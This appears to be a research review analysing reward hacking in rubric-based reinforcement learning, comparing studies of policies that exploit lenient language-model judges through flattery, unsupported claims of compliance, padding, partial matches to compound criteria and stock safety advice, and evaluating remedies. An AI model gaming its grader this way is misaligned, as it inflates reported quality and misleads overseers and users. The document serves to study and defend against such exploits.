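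### Exploits of particular criteria

Huang and colleagues describe the behaviour in less detail but say more about when it occurred. They assembled over 10,000 rubrics and trained their model in stages, starting with instructions where compliance is easy to check and moving on to creative and social tasks. In the early stages, which covered only a few capabilities, the policy quickly learned to exploit particular criteria, and the reward rose without real improvement. Some of these episodes caused what they call "catastrophic reward spikes", after which further training was useless.

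Huang and colleagues found the exploits by collecting answers with abnormally high rewards and sorting them into recurring patterns. The patterns they later penalised included sycophancy, or flattery of the user. This method detects a behaviour that doubles the reward within a few steps but misses one that adds a point or two over several hundred steps, because no single answer looks abnormal. The account is therefore good evidence that conspicuous exploits occurred, but it is not evidence about whether gradual ones did. They list the precise mechanisms of reward hacking among their open questions.

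### What the remedies do

Three of the four groups responded by adding criteria, but these differ greatly in how much they count. RLCF added an item to every checklist checking whether the answer directly addresses the request, without excessive or off-topic material and in a suitable tone. Its importance is 100 out of 100, the maximum for a single item, but it can still be a small part of the total.

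If a checklist has five other items weighted 80 each, the universal item's 100 brings the total to 500. An overview that fools the judge on all five but fails the universal item scores 400/500, or 80 per cent. A real answer that passes the universal item and misses one other scores 420/500, or 84 per cent, and is preferred. If it misses two, it scores 340/500, or 68 per cent, and the overview is preferred. The remedy works as long as real answers are nearly complete, which is least likely on difficult instructions.

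The reward used by He and colleagues is all-or-nothing, so an answer that fails any added criterion earns nothing. They added one criterion requiring the answer to be free of artefacts such as "very verbose self-evaluation" and another requiring it to be complete, with no sentence cut off at the end. Huang and colleagues use a more complicated formula, in which failing a critical criterion, such as one that detects reward hacking, also cancels the credit from all others.

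An added criterion helps only if the judge applies it correctly, so He and colleagues also improved the judge. They trained it first to imitate human verdicts and then with rewards for agreeing with human graders. Its agreement with human verdicts, measured by F1 score, rose from 0.515 to 0.728, close to the 0.723 of OpenAI's o3-mini. They found the original judge prone to exploitation and the fine-tuned one more robust, but they base this on reading answers and give no count. The criterion about self-evaluation may still be exploitable, because a judge that reads "very verbose" literally could let a single confident sentence pass. This concern is hypothetical, since nobody has shown a policy exploiting the wording.

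The best evidence for any of the added criteria comes from a removal test by He and colleagues. When they took their two criteria out of the training data, the policy tended to write answers that misled the judge through artefacts or excessive length. Because the behaviour came back when the criteria were removed, this is stronger evidence than an anecdote about an early run, though the comparison is qualitative. Their statement that the criteria "fully address this issue" refers to the exploits they knew of, and a policy that no longer praises itself may have found another way to get high scores from the judge.

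As evidence for their defence rubric, Huang and colleagues report that training became more stable and could continue for longer. But they introduced the rubric in the later stages, which also had different tasks and criteria. Some of the added stability may have come from those changes, especially since exploitation had been worst when training covered only a few capabilities.

On-policy distillation changes which answers the policy is likely to produce, but not the judge or the rubric. By the figures above, it worked better than the alternative, at least against claims and outlines. The judge's weakness remains, and a longer run or a different policy could still expose it.

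### Seeing an exploit and guarding against one

*AMARIS* (2026) describes a system that revises rubrics during training. The model that revises them keeps a list of lessons, and its instructions include a sample entry warning that a rubric for wit is "prone to sarcasm hacks". The entry only illustrates the format, so it is not evidence that any policy became sarcastic to earn points.

A single paper can contain both documented and hypothesised exploits. The prompt that Wang, Shi and colleagues wrote for GPT-4o-mini lists five sorts of shortcut: remarks aimed at the evaluator, unsupported claims of quality, plans that the answer never carries out, copied criteria or keywords, and repetition or padding. They document the first three in their runs, with examples and with flag rates for the unsupported claims and the plans. For copying and padding, the prompt shows only that they thought these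 worth guarding against. Huang and colleagues derived their defence rubric from answers that their own policy had written, so the behaviours it penalises are evidence of what they saw.

The three accounts from 2025 disclose very little. Apple's describes the problem in one sentence and gives a remedy. Ant Group's explains how the developers searched for exploits but not how many answers they found that used them. He and colleagues quote two of the offending remarks but don't say how often the policy made them. None of the three accounts gives enough information to work out how much of the reward was undeserved, or how much undeserved reward would have remained if the developers had noticed nothing.

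Developers can produce such figures with little extra work. Wang, Shi and colleagues used a list of phrases, saved answers from several checkpoints and a second pass by the judge they already had. A developer who has seen a policy praise its own answers knows which phrases to search for. But researchers have an incentive to use the observation to support a proposal instead. In each of these papers, the exploit is a reason to adopt something the paper proposes, whether an extra criterion, a defence rubric or a method of preparation. The published exploits are therefore mostly ones for which somebody had a remedy to offer, though this doesn't make the observations false.

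### Runs without a reported exploit

If a paper on rubric training mentions no exploit, there may have been none, or the developers may not have looked. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a small run that trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on instructions from the *AdvancedIF* benchmark. The average rubric score on 81 validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, while the average answer shrank from 1,097 tokens to 733. The shorter answers make padding an unlikely source of the gain, but they don't rule out other exploits, such as giving an outline instead of a full answer. The same 81 prompts were also used to choose the best checkpoint, which slightly inflates the gain.

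*Rubrics as Rewards* is more important because its medical runs are a common point of reference for the method. In the first version of the paper, Gunjal and colleagues list the lack of a controlled analysis of reward hacking risk as a limitation. They suggest that rubrics may resist reward hacking because separate, readable criteria should be harder to exploit than a reward model's opaque score, but they leave testing this to future work. They report no exploits in their own runs, but since they didn't investigate the risk, this isn't evidence that the runs were free of them.

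Gunjal and colleagues' main results would not have revealed a problem either. They trained Qwen2.5-7B for 300 steps with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then used the same judge to score the trained policies on 1,000 questions from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by clinicians. Those scores therefore can't reveal an exploit of that judge. For science, they trained separate policies and tested them on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. A program compares the chosen option with the answer key, and GPT-4o is used only if the program can't find the option in the text, so a policy can't raise its score on this test by exploiting GPT-4o-mini.

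| Reward used in training | HealthBench, marked by GPT-4o-mini | GPQA-Diamond, marked against a key |
|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-7B) | 0.082 | 0.303 |
| None (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) | 0.236 | 0.360 |
| Overall rating without a rubric | 0.249 | 0.341 |
| Overall rating against a reference answer | 0.316 | 0.378 |
| Weighted sum, rubrics by o3-mini | 0.256 | 0.333 |
| Weighted sum, rubrics by GPT-4o | 0.298 | 0.303 |
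| Overall rating with a rubric by o3-mini | 0.311 | 0.386 |
| Overall rating with a rubric by GPT-4o | 0.319 | 0.366 |

The policies trained on overall ratings with rubrics gained 6 to 8 percentage points on GPQA-Diamond. Fooling the judge alone could not produce this gain, so real learning took place. The learning may have been modest, because the instruction-tuned version of the same model already scores 0.360 without this training. Some of the gain over the base model could come from learning to give answers in the expected form.

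The result for the weighted sum with rubrics written by GPT-4o looks more suspicious, because training more than tripled the base model's HealthBench score but left its GPQA-Diamond score unchanged. But the two scores come from different policies trained on different questions, so they can't be compared as the training score and true score of one run. Many rubric points also reward explanation, while GPQA-Diamond scores only the final answer choice. The standard deviations over four repeated tests are about 0.02 to 0.05 for the rubric-trained policies, so most of the differences between neighbouring rows in the science column are within the noise.

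Gunjal and colleagues unintentionally ran a better check in an appendix, where they repeated the medical training with other judges, using overall ratings with rubrics. The policy trained against GPT-4o-mini scored 0.279, and those trained against three Qwen judges scored between 0.250 and 0.267. The appendix doesn't name the model that did the final scoring, but GPT-4o-mini was the judge throughout the main experiments. If it also scored these policies, the one trained against it led by only 0.012 to 0.029, and some of that lead could come from GPT-4o-mini giving better feedback during training. A policy that got most of its score by exploiting GPT-4o-mini's peculiarities should have led by more. The comparison would not reveal errors that GPT-4o-mini shares with the Qwen judges, since every policy could have learned to exploit them.

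Settling the matter would require the saved answers and a stronger judge. Mahmoud's group, which included Gunjal and a co-author, Bing Liu, later ran such a test on new runs and found that GPT-4o-mini had given undeserved credit.

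## Credit for criteria the answer does not meet

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI published this test in May 2026. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, in two runs on medical questions and two on science questions. In each domain, a weak judge supplied the reward for one run and a strong judge for the other. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had also used, and the strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. All training settings were the same, so the two runs in each domain differed only in the judge.

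To choose the judges, the researchers had seven candidates grade the untrained policy's answers to 1,000 prompts in each domain, then compared the verdicts with the majority vote of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the majority on 92.1 per cent of criteria in both domains. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 82.9 per cent in medicine and 75.8 per cent in science, and its errors were mostly generous. In science it wrongly credited more than four times as many criteria as it wrongly denied. Qwen3-30B-A3B was more lenient, wrongly crediting 37.1 per cent of medical criteria. GPT-OSS-120B costs considerably more to run than GPT-4o-mini, which is partly why developers often train with cheap, weak judges.

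### Counting the new credit that reference judges reject

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the exploitation rate, the weighted share of newly credited criteria that all three reference judges reject.

Suppose the judge newly credits four criteria, with weights 5, 3, 1 and 1. All three reference judges reject the weight-5 criterion and one of the weight-1 criteria. Two reject the weight-3 criterion, but the third accepts it, so it does not count as an exploit. The rate is (5 + 1)/10, or 60 per cent.

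| Domain | Training judge | Agreement with reference judges before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | Rises from 39% to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | Rises from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | Between 15% and 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | Between 19% and 28%, no upward trend |

The rewards followed a similar pattern. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, its score on the test prompts kept rising until the end of the run or very close to it. The reference judges' score for the medical policy rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250, then fell to 0.360 by step 450. Their score for the science policy rose from 0.302 to 0.357 by step 250 and stayed near that level. With GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, the training and reference scores moved closely together in both domains.

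Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run under GPT-4o-mini with larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. These reached higher reference scores than the 7-billion-parameter policy, but their exploitation rates also started near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 percentage points.

As an outside check, they tested the medical policies on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

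| Training judge | Step 0 | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 350 | Step 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.214 | 0.255 | 0.293 | 0.285 | 0.277 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.214 | 0.266 | 0.303 | 0.319 | 0.316 |

With the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, the score peaked at step 200 and then declined. With the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it rose until step 350 and then levelled off. Mahmoud and colleagues say that the weak-judge policy lost 25 per cent of its gain after the peak, but the scores they list for each checkpoint give 19 per cent. By this measure, the policy still finished well above the untrained model, but the weak judge's errors limited its improvement to about three-fifths of what training with the strong judge produced.

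### Errors from before training, and gains that run out

A rough calculation from GPT-4o-mini's error rates and the untrained policy's reference scores suggests that, before training, about a third of the credits it gave in medicine and about two-fifths of those in science were wrong. Only the rise from that starting point can be attributed to training, so an exploitation rate of 39 or 63 per cent at the first checkpoint is not evidence that the policy has learned to exploit anything.

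The runs with the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, document judge error but not an exploit that grew. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that stronger judges reduce exploitation but do not eliminate it, because the reference judges still rejected 15 to 28 per cent of GPT-OSS-120B's new credits. But by the same calculation, about a sixth of its credits to the untrained policy were also wrong. A judge with a steady error rate would produce a flat line at roughly this height even if the policy never learned to trigger the errors.

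Even the rise in the exploitation rate under the weak judge could in principle come from a fall in genuine gains. If GPT-4o-mini wrongly added 100 credits at every checkpoint while correct new credits fell from 156 to 54, the rate would rise from 39 per cent (100/256) to 65 per cent (100/154), as it did in medicine.

Real gains did run out in the medical run, where the reference score rose by 5.3 points in the first 50 steps and not at all between steps 250 and 450. The published counts help show how much of the rise this can explain. Mahmoud and colleagues found 53,447 wrong new credits over the four runs, about seven times as many under GPT-4o-mini as under GPT-OSS-120B. So about 46,800 came from the two runs with GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge. Each run had about 19 checkpoints, which gives around 1,200 wrong new credits per checkpoint, out of nearly 8,000 criteria.

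If the number of wrong new credits in medicine had stayed constant while their share of all new credits rose from 39 to 65 per cent, the number of sound new credits would have had to fall from about 1,900 per checkpoint to 650. The early improvement in the reference score was only 2.7 points per checkpoint, or slightly more than 200 criteria, so losing it would account for about a sixth of that fall. The rest of the rise must come from more wrong credits or less turnover among the sound ones. This calculation is rough because it ignores the weights and divides the cases evenly between medicine and science, but the shortfall is so large that considerable error would not eliminate it.

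The policy writes a new answer at each checkpoint, so a point it makes in one answer may be missing from the next. A wrongly credited criterion can be counted again only if it loses the credit in between. The two weak-judge runs had fewer than 16,000 test criteria between them, so the 53,447 cases average about three per criterion and can't all be separate tricks that the policies learned and kept. The reward curves are stronger evidence of an exploit than the exploitation rate, because GPT-4o-mini's score for the medical policy kept climbing for about 200 steps after the reference score had stopped rising.

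Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so the size of the rise could differ in a repeat. Its direction is better supported, because the rate rose in all four runs with GPT-4o-mini, including the two with larger policies, and in neither run with GPT-OSS-120B. Three of the four GPT-4o-mini runs used the same medical prompts, so they are repeats of one experiment with different policies rather than separate tests.

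A harder problem is that the reference judges may not closely match human experts. On about 3,200 expert verdicts per domain, GPT-OSS-120B had a macro-F1 of 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, as good as the reference judges. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5, four to six points lower. Measured against experts, the weak judge is therefore closer to the others than its disagreements with the reference judges suggest. Each reference judge agreed with the other two on 95 to 97 per cent of criteria. Agreement and macro-F1 are different measures, but the reference judges may share a strictness that experts do not. However, the experts graded answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, so their verdicts don't show how they would grade the longer answers that the trained policies wrote.

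### Three kinds of undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues also sorted the wrongly given credits by type. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the criterion, the training judge's explanation for crediting it and the reference judges' explanations for rejecting it. It then described the failure in one sentence, leaving out the subject matter, and a smaller model assigned that sentence to a category.

The table illustrates the three main categories with criteria from a RubricHub rubric that Yang and colleagues reproduce. The rubric is for a question about the age at which children typically get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation of the joint. The answers are invented.

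| Kind of error | Share of cases | What the criterion requires | Answer that wrongly earns credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only part of a compound criterion is met | 36.0% | Much less common after age 5 *and* very rare after age 7 | "It becomes uncommon after the age of 5." |
| The judge treats implied content as stated | 34.6% | An explicit statement that it is most common between ages 1 and 4 | "This is a classic toddler injury." |
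| The answer matches only loosely | 29.4% | Older children are safer because the bone hardens and widens and the ligament strengthens | "Children's elbows change as they grow." |

In the most common specific failure, at 32.9 per cent of cases, the judge accepted one required element when the criterion called for two, even though its instructions said to credit a criterion only if the answer met every part of it. In another 21.1 per cent, the judge credited answers that only touched on the right topic.

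The mix of errors barely changed during training and was nearly the same in medicine and science, and under the weak and strong judges. This suggests that the policies wrote more answers of a kind that the judge already tended to over-credit, rather than discovering a special trick such as the claims of compliance that Wang, Shi and colleagues saw. An audit of the judge before training could therefore have revealed what sort of errors to expect, though not how many. Adding a criterion against one bad habit would also be a difficult way to fix the problem, because no single habit accounts for most of the wrong credit.

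Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the stable mix reflects fundamental limits of judging by rubric. It could also reflect the rubrics themselves, since every run drew its criteria from the same collection, and a judge can always credit a compound criterion when the answer meets only half of it. The categories are also broad enough that a new exploit could appear without changing the shares much. For example, a judge that believed an answer's claim to be complete might be recorded as having inferred the missing content. Inferred content is itself hard to distinguish from a loosely matching concept, because the published example sentences for both describe a judge that accepted "broad plausibility" instead of what the criterion required.

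People might also disagree about whether to give credit in these cases. Some doctors would accept "a classic toddler injury" as an adequate statement of the age range. But training reinforces answers that benefit from such leniency on any criterion, so a policy can earn a large reward from answers that nearly meet many criteria but fully meet few.

### A warning signal that needs no judge

Checking every verdict with three frontier models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a second measure, the *self-internalization gap*, which uses only the policy's own probabilities. It compares how the policy writes with and without access to the rubric.

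At each checkpoint, they put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sample ten answers per prompt. They then calculate how probable the policy finds each of those answers, first with the rubric in view and then with the question alone. If $o$ is such an answer, $x$ the question, $C$ the rubric and $\ell$ the average log-probability per token, the gap is

$$\Delta=\operatorname{mean}\big[\ell(o\mid x)-\ell(o\mid x,C)\big].$$

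For example, if the average log-probability is −0.5 with the rubric and −0.8 without it, the gap is −0.3. The gap is normally negative because the policy wrote the answers with the rubric in view. As the gap approaches zero, the policy's ordinary answers become more like those it would write if it knew the criteria.

The gap is useful only if the answers written with the rubric are good and stay good. The reference judges scored them between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science throughout the weak-judge runs. Even the untrained policy reached 0.75 in medicine when it could see the rubric. No listed checkpoint of the medical policy trained under GPT-4o-mini scored above 0.38 without seeing the rubric. The gap therefore measures the distance to answers whose quality hardly changes.

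In each of the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the reference score was between 0.91 and 0.97. Two curves that both climb quickly and then flatten can easily correlate this strongly, so the position of the peak is a better test. In every run, the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the reference score's peak. For the medical runs with the weak judge, the two peaks coincided at step 250 for the 7-billion-parameter policy and at step 200 for the 14-billion-parameter one. The largest policy's gap peaked at step 325 and its reference score at step 400.

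A developer who stopped these three runs when the gap peaked would have lost at most 0.13 points of reference score out of 100, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points if they had stopped at the training judge's highest score. The difference is small, but the developer could not have told from the training judge's score that the later steps were useless.

A shift toward long, formulaic answers of both kinds does not seem to explain why the gap closes. Answers grew most under the weak judge, to 4.1 times their original length in medicine, compared with 2.8 times under the strong judge. If length were the cause, the gap should have closed most under the weak judge. Instead, it stopped closing or widened again there, while it kept closing under the strong judge.

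A developer can use the gap to decide when to stop training, but not to identify which credits are wrong. The gap also can't reveal what the rubric leaves out, because it uses answers written to the rubric as the ideal. In these runs, reference judges who compared answers without seeing the rubric preferred those from the untrained policy.

### The same divergence on unfamiliar questions

In August 2026, Yang and colleagues reported a similar split between judges in *Rubric Dropout*. Their evidence is not fully independent, because several of them also work at Scale AI, Yunzhong He is an author of both papers, and both groups used RubricHub and trained against GPT-4o-mini. But Yang and colleagues trained newer policies (Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters) and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold judge. They also tested the policies on different datasets, using the hardest part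 of HealthBench for medicine and, for science, 368 ResearchQA questions that had not appeared in training. No test rubric shared a criterion with the training rubrics, so an exploit that appears on these tests must be general behaviour of the policy rather than a response to particular criteria.

They measure an *overclaim fraction*, the share of all criteria that the training judge credits and the gold judge rejects. Unlike the exploitation rate, it includes errors the training judge was already making as well as new ones. But its denominator doesn't shrink when the policy stops improving, so the fraction can't rise just because the policy is gaining fewer correct credits.

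For the 8-billion-parameter medical policy, both scores rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 per cent. The gap between the two scores grew from 29 to 44 points. By step 600, the gold score in science had fallen more than 21 points from its peak of 67.5 per cent.

At that point, the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, credited 87.7 per cent of the medical criteria and the gold judge credited 48.7 per cent. The overclaim fraction was 41.5 per cent, so GPT-4o-mini credited about four-fifths of the criteria that the gold judge considered unmet. When Mahmoud and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on an untrained policy's medical answers, it credited only about one in seven of the unmet criteria. The two tests used different rubrics, policies and reference judges, so training did not cause all of the difference.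 But the difference indicates how lenient the judge can become in practice once a policy has adapted to it.

Some of the collapse in science may also have come from answers that were cut off before they reached the substance. Late in training, every answer reached the maximum permitted length, and most of the text was repeated headings and placeholder lists. The reward still failed, because the training judge continued to give credit for the criteria, but this is a different failure from accepting a near miss in a complete answer.

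Yang and colleagues tried to prevent the exploits by omitting a random part of each rubric at every training step. At least three criteria always remain, and all answers to a prompt are graded on the same ones so that their scores stay comparable. The idea is that generic criteria such as "well-organized" appear in many rubrics, so a fixed template that satisfies them can earn credit on almost every prompt. If such a criterion is sometimes missing, the template becomes a less reliable source of reward.

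The table compares ordinary training with runs that left out about half of the criteria. All figures are percentages, and the late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Policy and domain | Best gold score, full rubric | Late gold score, full rubric | Late gold score, half left out | Overclaim, full rubric | Overclaim, half left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 30.1 | 40.4 | 37.2 |
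| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 57.4 | 37.3 | 29.5 |
| 4B, medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 26.2 | 47.1 | 41.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 43.7 | 46.7 | 43.4 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 19.8 | 16.3 | 16.3 | 57.6 | 55.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 37.8 | 48.3 | 44.1 |

Dropout usually slowed the decline but did not stop it. The largest science policy still lost 16.4 points from its peak. Leaving out a criterion doesn't correct any of the judge's verdicts, so a habit that misleads the judge on most criteria will still earn reward whichever half of the rubric remains.

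The medical gains may also be due to chance. Yang and colleagues twice trained the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with half the criteria left out. Its late gold score was 26.2 in one run, which the table shows, and 23.1 in the other, slightly below the 23.2 from ordinary training. This three-point difference between identical set-ups is larger than the medical gain at 8 billion parameters. The science gain at that size is larger still, at 7 points, but it rests on a single pair of runs.

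The repeat also weakens the case for *block dropout*, a refinement that leaves out similarly worded criteria together so that a near-duplicate can't keep rewarding the same behaviour. For this policy, Yang and colleagues report that block dropout scored 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout, based on the later run of each method. In the earlier runs, ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher. Block dropout scored higher in the other five comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.2 points.

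### A policy graded by its own earlier self

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence from outside Scale AI. The team, mainly at Meta, trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to write research plans. For each research goal, a language model drew up a rubric of ten criteria from a published paper. The judge was a frozen copy of the model from before training. Unlike the model being trained, it could see the rubric.

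Goel and colleagues' judge was a version of the model that Mahmoud and colleagues later found the most lenient of their seven candidates. Goel and colleagues had also noticed that models of this size grade too generously, so they prompted the judge to list a plan's weaknesses before marking any criteria. The judge then checked the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, such as whether it was specific and used money and effort efficiently. A criterion earned credit only if the judge found no violation. To discourage padding, they deducted a full point from plans longer than 750 words. One point was also the most a plan could earn from its rubric.

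The judge's score rose throughout training, but the score from Claude 4 Sonnet, a stronger model that played no part in the reward, stopped rising with it after about step 120. Goel and colleagues observed that later plans contained more superfluous detail and suggest that this may have led the judge to score them too highly. The 750-word limit did not prevent this, since a policy can add unnecessary detail without exceeding it. Goel and colleagues chose the checkpoint at step 100 as their final model.

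On one guideline, the frozen copy rated the plans as increasingly efficient in cost and effort, while Claude 4 Sonnet rated them as less and less so. For a human standard, Goel and colleagues asked 25 machine-learning experts to compare plans from the step-100 policy with plans from the untrained one. Three experts gave a verdict for each of 100 research goals.

| Question put to the experts | Share preferring the trained policy |
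|---|---|
| More useful overall | 70.0% |
| Better at meeting the stated requirements | 77.1% |
| Sounder investigation | 72.5% |
| Clearer to carry out | 43.7% |
| More feasible, with less needless complexity | 36.4% |

The experts agreed with Claude 4 Sonnet that the plans had become needlessly complicated. Their agreement is stronger evidence of the exploit than another model's would be, although they judged feasibility as a whole rather than individual criteria. They also preferred the trained policy overall, which shows that an exploit on one dimension can develop while the answers improve on most others. The study can't show whether people would also have noticed the general divergence after step 120, because the experts never saw plans from that stage.

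The same experts' own rubric marks are a reason for caution about strict reference judges. The experts tended to give credit if a plan addressed a criterion at all, even imperfectly, and they marked 79.8 per cent of criteria as satisfied for the trained policy and 73.8 per cent for the untrained one. When a panel of frontier models repeated the experts' comparisons, agreement was well above chance but low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.297 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Model judges are therefore more reliable for finding the direction of a change across many answers than for deciding whether a particular credit was deserved.

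### Letting a program make some of the decisions

One remedy for judges crediting answers that only come close is to leave fewer decisions to them. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a method, RLR³, developed at Huawei for questions about images. RLR³ divides the criteria into those a program can check and those that need judgement.

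For a criterion a program can check, a language model extracts the value from the answer, and the program compares it with the correct one. The language model isn't given the correct value, so it can't copy it by mistake. It isn't given the image either, because it might then work out the solution itself and credit the policy for something the answer omits. A judge still decides the remaining criteria. If an answer fails any essential criterion, its reward is zero.

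In the bicarbonate example, the model would look for a dose in the long answer and find only "a cautiously reduced dose". The program would have no number to compare with 150 mEq, so the criterion would fail. Because the dose is essential, the answer would get no credit for its explanations.

Yu and colleagues also trained the model that reads and judges answers. On held-out answers, its verdicts matched the combined verdicts of several frontier models on 95.0 per cent of criteria, up from 71.7 per cent before this training. They then measured how often it gave undeserved credit to 1,000 deliberately bad answers, 250 of each kind.

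| Kind of bad answer | Full method | Model can see the correct values | No program check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning without a final answer | 11.5% | 15.7% | 15.1% |
| Irrelevant | 1.5% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Wrong but plausible | 5.6% | 7.5% | 7.1% |
| Written to attack the judge | 18.0% | 22.4% | 21.2% |

Both precautions reduced the errors, but neither came close to eliminating them. On ordinary answers, all three versions were about equally accurate, so an audit that used only such answers would have missed the difference. The attacks succeeded more often on the criteria that a program checked (21.4 per cent) than on those left to the judge (13.7 per cent). The program compares values exactly, but a language model must first find the value in the answer, and an attack can mislead the model.

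These rates come from attacks on a fixed judge, so they don't show that RLR³ prevents exploits from growing during training. The evidence from training is indirect. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B on three datasets and compared RLR³ with a reward that checks only the final answer. Before training, the model averaged 73.5 on 15 benchmarks.

| Training data | Final answer checked | RLR³ |
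|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 |

RLR³ scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher and held its gains over more of the run. But the baseline was not rubric training with an ordinary judge, so the benefit could come from rewarding intermediate steps rather than from checking them more strictly. For both methods, Yu and colleagues also picked the checkpoint with the best average on the same 15 benchmarks, which somewhat inflates all the scores.

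How much the method would help in medicine depends on the rubrics. A program could check about 61 per cent of the criteria in the data that Yu and colleagues used to train their judging model, because the answers to questions about images are often numbers, labels or positions. Medical rubrics contain some criteria of this kind, such as a dose or an age range. But a program can't decide whether an answer explains why the first correction of a patient's blood acidity should be partial, so a judge would still have to distinguish an explanation from a sentence that is merely on the same topic.

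## Higher rubric scores for worse answers

Even a judge that made no mistakes would have preferred the bicarbonate answer that leaves out the dose. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this kind of failure in the medical policy they trained against GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger of their two training judges. They paired its final answers to 500 questions with the untrained model's answers, and had their three reference judges compare each pair with and without the rubric.

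The three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when they judged without it. The same models made both sets of judgments, so the training judge's leniency can't explain the reversal.

### Marks without a rubric

The rubric-free judges scored each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and then gave it an overall score. They judged every pair in both orders. Mahmoud and colleagues averaged the results and later repeated the comparison on HealthBench questions.

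| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

All three judges lowered the overall mark, by between 0.74 (Claude) and 1.39 (Gemini).

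Judging with and without the rubric both produced a clear majority on 432 of the 500 prompts. Without the rubric, the judges preferred the untrained answer on 82 per cent of the prompts where the trained answer won under the rubric (304 of 373), and on 86 per cent of those where the untrained answer won (51 of 59). The rubric's verdict was therefore almost useless for predicting which answer the same models would prefer without it.

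Mahmoud and colleagues also compared all four of their main runs. The growth in answer length comes from a separate part of their analysis.

| Domain | Training judge | Growth in answer length | Change in overall mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 4.1 times | −2.26 |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 2.8 times | −0.95 |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 2.4 times | −1.65 |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 1.6 times | −0.31 |

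The second row describes the same run as the earlier table, where the fall was 1.02. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the smaller figure here probably comes from GPT-5.4 alone, and the larger one is probably the average of three judges. The paper's plot of the four runs uses GPT-5.4 as the only rubric-free judge, and GPT-5.4's figure in the detailed comparison is −0.94.

A better judge cut the medical decline by more than half and the science decline by about four-fifths. But in science, the policy trained against the strong judge still won only 37.6 per cent of rubric-free comparisons with the same model before training. GPT-OSS-120B also makes errors, so the remaining decline may not be due to the rubric gap alone.

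### More weight on contents than on faults

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics reward answers for including things and rarely penalise them for faults. They had a language model classify the 12,956 criteria for the 500 prompts. *Presence-based* criteria, which an answer meets by containing something, made up 90.2 per cent of the weight. *Absence-based* criteria, which concern errors and unwanted content, made up 8.6 per cent, and the rest fitted neither class. During training, the share of presence-based criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of absence-based criteria it met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent.

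The last column below multiplies each category's weight by its change, which shows where the policy's extra rubric points came from.

| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met before | Met after | Points gained out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% | 6.2 |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% | 3.2 |
| Safety advice, such as seeing a doctor | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% | 2.9 |
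| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% | 0.8 |
| Style and formatting | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% | 0.6 |
| No incorrect statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% | 0.1 |
| No breach of a constraint | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% | −0.3 |

Safety advice accounted for more than a fifth of the gain but only about a twelfth of the rubric's weight. A policy can earn this credit with a stock sentence, although many patients do need the advice. Nearly half of the gain came from specific statements, for example that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy. A judge that grades correctly gives that credit only if the answer includes the fact, which means that much of the improvement on the rubric was real.

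The policy can also add false statements alongside those facts. If it had failed every absence-based criterion by the end of training, it would have lost only about 4.4 points compared with its starting score, while it gained 13.4 on the presence-based criteria. This scoring favours adding another relevant statement even when it may be false.

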